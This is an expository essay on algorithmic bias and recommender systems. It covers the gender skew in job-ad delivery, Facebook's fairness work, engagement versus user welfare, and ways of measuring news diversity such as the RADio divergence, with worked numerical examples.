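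Facebook's suggested bids support this. They were higher on average for women, especially in the age group where the careers advert had the widest gap. Retailers have a reason to pay more to reach women, because women who clicked on an online shop's adverts were more likely to buy something than men who did.

The careers site could lose more auctions for women than for men and still pay almost the same average price per click, which was 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 cents for women. It set the same maximum bid for everyone and paid only when it won, so its average left out the expensive auctions for women that it lost. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports Tucker's view that tiny price differences can add up, but lost auctions better explain why more men than women saw the ads.

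Because those prices were nearly identical, a dollar spent on women bought almost exactly as many clicks as a dollar spent on men, so the campaign would do well on a rough version of Becker's test. Becker had hoped that competition would limit discrimination, because an unprejudiced employer could cheaply hire the workers whom others turned away. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that in their case the group losing out costs more to reach, so competition works against that group.

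Men also got more views on the three other advertising platforms tested. On Google, a $181 campaign produced about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021).

For Facebook, this is mainly a conflicting-objective complaint. Selling women's attention to the highest bidder brings in revenue, and better predictions would leave that attention just as expensive. Lambrecht and Tucker show that women were not less likely to click, but they could not see Facebook's predictions. The software may have wrongly predicted that women would click less, in which case accurate predictions would have won the careers site some more auctions for women. The suggested bids make price the likelier cause, but a technical fault may explain part of the gap between how many men and women saw the ad.

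For the careers site, the same outcome came from a poor proxy. The site wanted to inform men and women alike, but its instruction was to get clicks at up to 20 cents each, which it could have changed. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) simulated a market where women cost 10% more to reach. Equal bids reached disproportionately many men, particularly on a small budget, but in some conditions a single bid could reach men and women in proportion.

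Lambrecht and Tucker tried the more obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook automatically refused the adverts because US law does not allow an employer to aim a job advert at one sex. The researchers suggest that platforms instead let advertisers ask for an advert to be shown equally to men and women. They also doubt that publishing the code would have helped regulators foresee the problem, since it would probably have shown only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down.

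Price cannot explain every skew in who sees job adverts. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared pairs of adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. Rival advertisers should raise the price of reaching women equally for both adverts, but Facebook showed them to significantly different mixes of men and women, while LinkedIn did not.

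Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, told The Intercept (2021) that users' past behaviour might be responsible for the skew, and that Facebook may be overruling advertisers who want a broad audience. If men do click Domino's adverts more often, and Facebook's model predicts the difference accurately, the complaint is about aims. If the model exaggerates the difference, at least part of the skew is a technical fault. The delivery figures alone don't show which is the case, so an auditor would also need the predicted and actual click rates for each sex.

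### Facebook's fairness team

A company can work hard to fix technical faults without changing its objective. Hao (2021) argues in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that Facebook did this with its Responsible AI team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of the company's first algorithms for targeting content at users, founded the team in April 2018 with a broad brief to study how Facebook's algorithms affected society. That September he met Mark Zuckerberg, and bias became the team's top priority.

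The team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups of users, for example to see whether speech recognition works equally well for all accents. The teams running the news feed did not have to use it. They tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement too much.

Fairness Flow is good for finding technical bias but much less useful to someone who objects to what the feed promotes. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights, asked Hao, "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?" Hao cites an internal Facebook presentation from 2016 that attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to the company's own recommendation tools. A model could predict those joins equally well for every group of users and still recommend the extremist groups.

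Facebook disputed much of this. It told Hao that it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that several other teams also worked on misinformation. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary of the affair by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, said Hao had mischaracterised how the company ranked content, what Quiñonero did and how his group operated. The summary adds that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech Facebook removed in one recent period. That figure covers only the hate speech Facebook caught, so it doesn't measure how widely the ranking spread the rest.

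Facebook was right that engagement was not its only aim. In 2018 Zuckerberg proposed reducing the distribution of posts that came close to breaking the rules. The disagreement was about how much engagement the company would give up for other aims. If divisive posts were driving people away in the long run, engagement was a poor proxy for Facebook's own growth. Hao's evidence suggests that its leaders expected the opposite. An internal task force on polarisation proposed several remedies in 2018 and acknowledged that some were "antigrowth". Most of the remedies did not go ahead. If that account is right, the complaint about polarisation still stands after both questions, and no result from Fairness Flow could have answered it.

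### When "unbiased" means profitable

Kasy argues that the usual definitions of bias leave out such complaints. In one of his two invented cases, a company uses software to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. The software predicts that one Black employee is likely to have children and another to care for elderly relatives, and the company promotes their white colleagues instead. An economist testifies that the system is not biased, because it maximises profits as intended. In the other case, a university admits minority students with lower predicted grades to partly correct for their underrepresentation, and an auditor concludes that this system is biased.

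In both verdicts, bias means departing from an objective that the speaker regards as legitimate, such as profit or grades. By that definition, a company that pursues profit perfectly cannot be biased, whatever it does to its staff. Kasy calls this substitution of owners' interests for those of disadvantaged groups an "ideological sleight of hand". He would rather ask how decisions affect people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

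The news site with contented readers supports his view. It passes Becker's test, and no evidence could change that, because the page already maximises both clicks and the owner's money. An auditor who reports only that the site is "unbiased" has told the editor nothing about council news.

Kasy says that most, but not all, definitions work this way. A page with ten celebrity stories and no council stories would break a rule requiring equal exposure, whatever the operator's objective. But a rule that ignores the objective can also be a bad one. Hao reports that members of Facebook's policy team took fairness to mean that a misinformation filter should not affect conservatives more than liberals. Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, however, if one side posted more misinformation, the filter should flag more of its posts.

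According to a former researcher, the policy team once blocked a filter that had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and insisted that it affect both sides equally, which would have made it useless. A spokesperson denied that the team had a pattern of obstructing such work, but would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Equal exposure and equal impact are aims that need to be argued for like any other.

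Kasy's alternative needs some adapting before it can help the editor. To keep his model simple, he assumes that each person's welfare depends only on how the system treats that person. But council news often affects people who don't read it. A resident who never visits the site may keep the local library because enough neighbours read about the planned closure and went to the meeting. An evaluation that counted only what each reader gains from reading would find little loss when a contented reader missed the story, so it would be little better than Becker's test at detecting the problem the editor is complaining about.

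### Is the line too blurred to use?

One might object that choosing an objective is itself a technical act. Engineers decide which behaviour to predict, over what period, and how to measure a model's errors, and these decisions affect what people see. A model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare kind of story. If council stories make up 1% of the views in its test data, predicting 2% for them when the correct figure is 7% adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average error. An engineer who accepts that error has judged how much council stories matter, perhaps without noticing.

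This is a good reason not to treat engineering decisions as neutral, but the first question still works. Accurate predictions would remove the complaint in this example, so the fault is technical, even though a value judgement allowed it to persist.

The objection is a more serious problem for the second question, which assumes that the operator has a real goal to compare with the proxy. The owner of the news site may want clicks this quarter and subscribers next year, and may never have decided how many of one to give up for the other. At Facebook, executives and the staff working on misinformation evidently wanted different things. In such cases, the operator's goal can't be used to show that the proxy is poor, because the operator hasn't settled on one.

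Operators can also choose whichever explanation suits them after the fact, calling an unpopular decision a bug or claiming that an embarrassing bug was intended. Their past behaviour helps test these explanations. YouTube's switch away from clicks is good evidence that clicks were never its real goal. An operator that has known for years what its proxy misses, and has kept using it anyway, probably wants what the proxy delivers, unless it has nothing better to measure.

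### The same page at a public broadcaster

Since the second question depends on the operator's goal, a complaint can change category when the site gets a new operator. Suppose a public broadcaster takes over the news site with contented readers, and the broadcaster's charter requires it to keep residents informed about local government. It keeps the same software, the homepage still has ten celebrity stories, and the editor makes the same complaint. Perfect click predictions would still not help. But a system that achieved the broadcaster's real goal would show people council news, so the complaint is now about a poor proxy.

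This makes the editor's job much easier. Under the old owner, the editor had to persuade the operator to want something new. Now the editor only has to show that clicks fail to measure something the operator already wants. The engineers can no longer defend the page by saying that it gets as many clicks as possible, because maximising clicks was never the broadcaster's purpose.

A slogan like "Keeping our region informed" doesn't by itself put a commercial owner in the same position as a broadcaster with a charter. If the owner has never accepted fewer clicks in order to carry council news, the slogan is weak evidence of its goal. Even a real charter may settle only part of the dispute. If the broadcaster thinks one council story per page is enough and the editor wants two, correcting the proxy will get the editor one. They still disagree about aims when it comes to the second story, and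 whether the page should carry it depends on who has the power to set those aims.

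## Checking whether engagement reflects what users want

The third news site's readers were content only by assumption. A real editor who objects to the same ten celebrity stories could mean that readers want to know what the council is doing but click on gossip anyway, so the page serves them badly. Or the editor could mean that residents should know about the council whether or not they want to. Critics often fail to separate these complaints, and describe something as a harm to society when users would also like to be rid of it.

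A critic who calls a recommender biased may object to how it treats its users, or may have a third-party aim, meaning a goal held by people other than the operator and the user. The complaint is about the treatment of users if the critic would be satisfied once every user got the feed they would choose after some thought, and otherwise the critic has a third-party aim. A better measure of what users want can improve a feed that serves them badly. An operator that depends on loyal users may adopt such a measure for its own benefit, because engagement is then a poor proxy for its interests. A third-party aim may require showing people things they would not have chosen, which better knowledge of their wishes can't justify.

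### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask how a platform that cares only about its users' welfare could still serve them badly. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

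In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform, and only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's benefit.

The outcome depends on four quantities. Each item brings an average benefit v while the user is still interested. The time it takes would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness".

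A session then has two stages. While interest lasts, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no benefit and cost W each. Adding the stages together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1:

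| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more tempting | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of five items, but one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other. An operator that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the operator keeps making the first feed more tempting, sessions lengthen until p passes 0.8, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

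They prove that the feed that maximises engagement can differ from the one that benefits users most for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold users' interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05, value, v, always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best feed for the user has sessions of two items. By their formula, maximising engagement would then reduce the user's benefit by at most about 0.56, from around 4.

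An operator that removes everything tempting can make users worse off if the tempting items are also better. For example, if v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit rises from 4 to 5.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out habits that build up over months and assumes that people correctly predict how much time they will waste. It also assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want.

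### What users say about their own feeds

Researchers can check whether people want what a real feed shows them by asking about the items it chose. Milli and colleagues did this in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they took the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the first ten from the chronological feed, mixed them in random order, and asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one.

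Overall, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But for political tweets, users rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. By this measure, engagement ranking was hardly better than recency at finding what people wanted, and it was worse for political tweets.

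The ranked political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed as a whole to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Facebook had seen something similar in its own research. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this a natural pattern, but Moehring and colleagues reply that ranking helps to create it by rewarding people for making such posts.

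Milli and colleagues then tried an exploratory alternative, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that user had rated. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side had been dropped. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

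Ranking tweets by users' own ratings is an improvement for a critic who thinks Twitter makes its users miserable, but a step backwards for one who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets that users rated, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that they would have welcomed. The researchers also tested a version that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, but it added an aim that was not in the users' ratings.

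*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 say they want in a feed with what they engage with. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but engaged with them no more. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

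The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have it and the final sample was only 20. In interviews, each participant arranged posts into a feed for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. On average, these feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random orderings did, and they put more credible sources at the top.

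Four participants still ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. Asking people for their considered preferences may therefore not be enough if they lack the knowledge to act on them.

### Functional misalignment

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers a general explanation for such gaps. She defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the observable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that this behaviour is supposed to indicate. The mismatch can arise without anyone intending it. Better prediction won't fix it, and a system that predicts reactions perfectly may even make it worse.

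Lerman proposes three mechanisms. The first is observability mismatch, in which quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour learns mostly from the reactions. The second is feedback loops, in which what people see affects what they do, and their actions become the next round of training data. The third is collective effects, such as polarisation, which emerge when this happens to millions of people at once. Her conceptual paper contains no new data, so evidence for each mechanism has to come from elsewhere.

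Observability mismatch has the most direct evidence. The Twitter audit found that engagement ranking differs from users' stated preferences on political content, and Epstein and colleagues found a broader gap on X. They measured how closely people's stated values matched the values expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, a fairly good match, but the values that the ranking amplified scored −0.15.

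Users' values matched those in posts they reposted more closely than those in posts they replied to. For Democrats, the match was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. For Republicans, it was 0.28 and 0.06. The reply figures are uncertain because replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65.

None of this establishes Lerman's explanation, that quick reactions are easier to predict. X chose to weight replies heavily, and that alone could produce much of the gap. If so, X could narrow the gap by changing a few weights.

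As evidence of feedback loops, Lerman cites MusicLab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which participants chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that gained an early lead attracted more listeners, and the same song could do well in one group and badly in another under identical conditions. This is direct evidence that a popularity ranking can reinforce itself, but MusicLab had no model that learned each user's tastes.

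The evidence for a loop in personalised feeds is weaker. Epstein and colleagues suspect that angry replies bring Democrats more of the posts that provoke them, but say this still needs a causal test. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) also presents a self-reinforcing engagement loop as a hypothesis, and describes mixed results from large field experiments that changed the feed.

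Collective effects have the least direct support. A 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, changed Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that alternative rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, a change it calls small. But experiments that alter only some people's feeds can't detect what happens when everyone starts writing posts to suit the ranking, so these results do not refute Lerman either.

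She also puts users' preferences and society's welfare on the same side of the mismatch. The re-ranked tweets suggest that the two can conflict, because the feed users preferred contained less from their opponents.

### When people say what sounds respectable

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, with good reason. Telling a researcher that you want more news about the council takes almost no effort, whereas reading it takes ten minutes. People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Even in the young adults' study, where participants paid for a feed with coins, their choices had little consequence because nobody had to use the feed they paid for.

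Kim and colleagues used invented users partly so that participants would feel less pressure to look good. This may help, but it also changes what the study measures, since people readily recommend things to others that they would never read themselves. The feeds participants built for invented users were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, whereas Twitter users rating tweets for themselves preferred their own side. Some of that difference may come from the choice of posts, which the researchers had balanced.

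Long experiments also suggest that engagement ranking gives users something they value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, and those users spent less time on the platform and came back less often, even after months or years. On Twitter, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

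Time spent could reflect temptation alone, but return visits are harder to explain that way. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, though real people also open apps out of habit or because their friends are there. The ranked feeds in these comparisons used measures of quality as well as engagement, so we can't credit their results to engagement alone.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding surveys about individual posts to an engagement ranking can improve retention. If people answered surveys only to look good, using their answers to rank posts should drive them away, so the finding is good evidence that the answers contain real information. Some of that evidence, however, comes from reports by platform staff that outsiders can't check. Operators therefore have reason to consult both survey answers and behaviour, and to investigate further where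 the two disagree.

### What the operator can check

Platforms survey a random sample of users about whether a particular post was worth their time, which avoids relying on the minority who click and comment a lot. But each user answers very few questions, so a model has to predict the rest. At one platform in the workshop, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

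Such predictions are poor guides to what one person wants at one moment, but averages over thousands of real answers can still show whether a change that raised engagement also made people more satisfied. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys in this way, and also asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the earlier example, someone who wanted two items and viewed five has viewed three unwanted ones, which implies that p is 0.75. Minimising regret is a bad target, however, because people who give up the platform entirely have no regret.

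Measures of return visits need to include the people who stopped coming. Suppose half of a site's readers view two stories a day and the other half view six. If the lighter readers all leave, the average per active reader rises from four to six while total reading falls by a quarter. The two-selves model predicts longer sessions from fewer people when a feed has become too moreish.

Cancellations are a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but they are rare. On the news site where one celebrity click in 500 leads to a cancellation, 1,000 visits produce 600 such clicks and about one cancellation, which could easily be chance. The pattern would only be clear after something like 100,000 visits and about 120 cancellations. People also cancel because of the price or a change of job, so the site needs to compare these readers with similar ones who see a different page.

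Operators can measure a change's lasting effects by leaving out a random comparison group of users and following both groups over a long period. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most tests before a launch last only a week or two, which can give the wrong answer. When Facebook removed some quality measures from one group's ranking, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group.

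Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such comparisons continuously for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and have an independent party audit them. Publication would also help outsiders, because an operator that knows its feed is driving people away could no longer claim to give them what they want.

### A contented reader and an unhappy editor

Suppose the news site does well on all these checks. Readers say the page was worth their time, they keep coming back and nobody cancels. After a year, a comparison group whose page included two council stories is no more satisfied than other readers. The owner can then reject the claim that the site serves its readers badly.

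The editor can accept all of this and still want the council stories. Like Kasy's model, the two-selves model leaves out the effects of one person's reading on others, such as the resident whose library closes. Surveying more readers about their own satisfaction won't reveal that loss.

An operator can also ask users how posts affect other people. Facebook has surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis in which posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world". These answers are useful evidence of what users think a post does to others, but they come only from people who use the platform. A resident who never opens the news site won't receive its survey.

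## Turning diversity and editorial judgement into measures

Surveys of contented readers can't support the complaint, so the editor of the news site says instead that the page is not diverse enough. Nobody can test that claim, or program a ranking to fix the problem, until the editor specifies in what respect the stories should differ, for which readers, and what mix of stories the page should be compared with.

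### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers most often study variety within one user's list, and they usually measure it by intra-list distance, the average difference between all pairs of items. Suppose the news site scores a pair of stories 1 if one is a council story and the other a celebrity story, and 0 if both are the same kind. A page of ten stories has 45 pairs. If all ten are celebrity stories, the page scores 0. If two are council stories, 16 pairs are mixed and the page scores 16/45, or about 0.36. An even split scores highest, at 25/45, or about 0.56.

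Variety across all users needs other measures. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, describe two. Coverage is the share of available items that the system recommends to at least one person. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can show how unevenly the audience is divided among items.

A system can increase variety across users while reducing it within each list. Suppose the news site has ten council stories and ten celebrity stories. If everyone gets the same page with five of each, every list is as varied as it can be, but half the stories reach nobody. If the site instead sends the council stories to the few visitors who like them and the celebrity stories to everyone else, all twenty stories reach someone, but no list has any variety. Bengani and colleagues describe a similar result at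 Spotify, where personalised podcast recommendations made individual listeners' streams 11.5% less diverse, while diversity across the whole service rose by almost 6%.

Exposure to opposing views depends on what the reader already thinks, so the same list can challenge some readers and reassure others, while exposure to minority voices depends on who is speaking, whatever their opinion. A homepage with five stories quoting the council's ruling party and five quoting the opposition shows each party's supporters plenty of the other side, but it may quote nobody from the town's minorities. Replacing an opposition story with an interview of a minority shopkeeper who backs the ruling party would increase exposure to minority voices but show that party's supporters slightly less of their opponents.

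*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, which is variety that a computer can count, from normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as strengthening democracy. The editor wants normative diversity, so has to say what democracy requires of the news.

### What democracy asks of a recommender

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that theories of democracy differ on this because they rest on different expectations of citizens.

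In liberal theories, people decide for themselves what they need to know. They should be able to cast an informed vote and hear about emergencies, but otherwise they may read what they like, including celebrity news. Helberger suggests that reading narrowly can deepen people's expertise, which would make some filter bubbles "expertise bubbles". By this standard, the news site's page is acceptable on most days, though perhaps not in the weeks before a council election.

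Participatory theories hold that citizens have a duty to take an interest in their community's affairs, and that the news should equip them to take part. In one of Helberger's examples, which fits the news site exactly, a recommender could nudge someone who spends a lot of time on celebrity news or sport to try some politics. The editor's demand for two council stories on everyone's page is participatory in this sense.

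Deliberative theories put more weight on argument, so readers should encounter views that challenge their own. Two stories repeating the council's case for closing the library would satisfy a participatory editor more easily than a deliberative one, who would also want the case against closing it. Personalisation could help, because a system that records what someone has read can search for arguments they have not yet seen.

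Critical theories, which Helberger only touches on, focus on the voices that the news usually leaves out. An editor following them would look for residents who depend on the library and whom reporters seldom quote, and would not insist on a calm or balanced tone.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories, which focus on resolving conflicts rationally. It calls for more attention to agonism, the view that conflict is a permanent and legitimate part of politics. An editor guided by deliberative theory might leave a bitter row between councillors off the homepage because of its tone, while one guided by agonism might lead with it.

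Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) work with all four models in *Recommenders with a mission*. They regard none as inherently better and think each media company should choose the one that suits its mission. That leaves the choice to the news site's owner, who could adopt the liberal model and call the page diverse without changing it.

### Five measures

To make the models usable, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures.

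Calibration compares the articles a user receives with those the user has read before, either by topic or by reading difficulty. A score of 0 means a perfect match.

Fragmentation measures how little users' lists overlap, averaged over pairs of users. It compares news events instead of articles, so two people who read different reports of the library vote still have that event in common.

Activation compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all available articles. Software rates the tone of each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the measure ignores the sign, so a furious article and a jubilant one count alike.

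The representation measure compares the mix of opinions in the recommendations with a target mix. The target can reflect how common each opinion is in the available articles, give every opinion an equal share, or invert the usual shares so that rare opinions appear most often. Because opinions are hard to identify with software, researchers often count mentions of political parties instead.

Alternative Voices asks whether people from minorities are as likely as others to make it from the available articles into the recommendations. The original formula is

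(q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻)

where p⁺ and q⁺ count mentions of minority people in the available and the recommended articles, and p⁻ and q⁻ do the same for everyone else. If the available articles mention minority people 10 times and others 90 times, and a page mentions them 2 and 9 times, the score is (2/10) / (9/90) = 2. Minority people were twice as likely to reach the page.

The models want different results:

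| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A high score is therefore not necessarily good. If every reader of the news site got a different page, Fragmentation would be high, which would suit a liberal owner but worry a participatory editor.

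The five measures originally had different scales, and only Fragmentation took account of the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) redefined them all as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two mixes, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It also added an optional discount for rank, because people are less likely to see items further down. The first article counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. With this discount, two council stories at the bottom of a ten-slot page make up 7% of the page's total weight, while one in second place makes up 17%.

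### Measuring the news site's page

Visitors to the news site are equally likely to click in every slot, so the site needs no position discount. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) also turns the discount off, because it studies diversity regardless of position.

Let P be the mix the editor wants, 20% council news and 80% other stories. Let Q be the mix on the page, and M the average of P and Q. The divergence is

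JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) log₂ P(x).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict the kind of story drawn at random from a mix. It is 0 if all the stories are of one kind and 1 if they are split evenly between two kinds.

With no council stories on the page, M is 10% council news. The entropies are 0.4690 for M, 0.7219 for P and 0 for Q, so the divergence is 0.4690 − 0.3610 − 0 = 0.108 bits. With one council story, M is 15% council news and the divergence is 0.6098 − 0.3610 − 0.2345 = 0.014. With two, the page matches the target and the divergence is 0.

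The first council story removes 87% of the divergence, leaving little for the second to remove, though the editor may value both equally. The RADio papers use the square root of this formula because it behaves like an ordinary distance. On that scale the three pages score 0.33, 0.12 and 0, and the first story removes only 64%. Both scales rank the pages in the same order but assign different values to a second council story.

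The choice of comparison matters even more. The site could compare the page with the editor's 20%, with the stories its reporters file, or with what its visitors have read before. If the reporters write ten stories of each kind, half are about the council, while the visitors have read only celebrity news.

| Council stories in ten slots | Compared with past reading (0%) | Compared with the editor's target (20%) | Compared with available stories (50%) |
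|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.073 | 0 |

The all-celebrity page perfectly matches what visitors read in the past, but only because the site never showed them anything else. The site's owner could present the resulting score of 0 as proof that the page suits its readers.

The editor also has to decide whether the target applies to every page or to the site as a whole. If half the visitors get four council stories and the other half get none, council news fills exactly 20% of all the slots, and the divergence for the whole site is 0. The average divergence per page is 0.071. The editor wants council news on every visitor's page, so the editor needs to use the page-by-page figure.

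In a longer version of the RADio paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tried the measures on data from Microsoft's MSN News. They compared four models that predict clicks with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. Intra-list distance, based on the words in the articles, was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all four models, so it hardly distinguished them. The models scored lower on Calibration (0.57 to 0.58) than the popular list (0.65) and the random selection (0.66), as one would expect of software trained on readers' past clicks. But the scores also depend on how the articles are labelled. Sorting them into finer topics raised Calibration from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, although the recommendations stayed the same.

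The results for minority voices are much weaker. The researchers counted anyone named in an article as a minority voice if that person had no Wikipedia page, a method the researchers call oversimplified. It would include an obscure millionaire and exclude a well-known minority politician.

Unlike the original ratio, the divergence also does not show whether minority people are over- or under-represented. If one in ten people mentioned in the available stories belongs to a minority, a page that mentions no minority people has a divergence of about 0.05, and so does a page on which they make up three in ten of those mentioned. The old ratio is 0 for the first page and nearly 4 for the second. A critical newsroom that aimed for a high divergence could reach it by removing the people it wanted to promote. In the MSN News test, the random selection had the highest Alternative Voices score, although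 it favours nobody.

### Putting an editor's judgement into numbers

Editors judge particular stories as well as the overall mix. The most direct way to record their judgements of stories is to have them score each one for importance, say from 0 to 10, and report the average for each page. But each story is scored separately. If reporters file five stories on a library vote and the editor gives each a 9, the five could take up half the page, even though the editor would have run only the best two. A single score also doesn't show whether a story is urgent, well written or important for years to come.

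The site could instead compare its ranking with an editor's front page. Suppose the editor picks two council stories and eight of the ten celebrity stories. The all-celebrity page shares eight of its ten stories with the editor's, so the two agree 80%. A page with both council stories, six of the editor's celebrity choices and two other celebrity stories also agrees 80%. The editor is complaining about the all-celebrity page and would be happy with the mixed one, but both get the same score because the method treats every slot as equally important. The method also gives no credit for a good story that the editor overlooked, and it copies the editor's habits, which may include watching the click figures.

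A single value such as recency is easier to measure, since every article has a publication time. One news engineer interviewed by Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* said that weather stories have a clear expiry date, which editors can partly control. Another pointed out that a "most read" list covering the past 24 hours will still be led by yesterday's favourite at four in the afternoon. Recency doesn't measure how long a story stays useful. Yesterday's report on the library matters until the public consultation closes, whereas this morning's story about a celebrity's haircut may be stale by lunch.

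Published research offers little help in combining editorial values with personal relevance, although some groups have tested these values with readers. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe POPROX, a research newsletter that sends subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles. They still rely largely on "taste-testing", or looking at the recommendations to judge whether they seem right, and they are not satisfied with it.

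### What newsrooms mean by diversity

People who work on the same recommender may not agree on what to measure. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 staff at a Dutch public broadcaster, a public news organisation and a library. They also gave each person 15 items from their own field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five.

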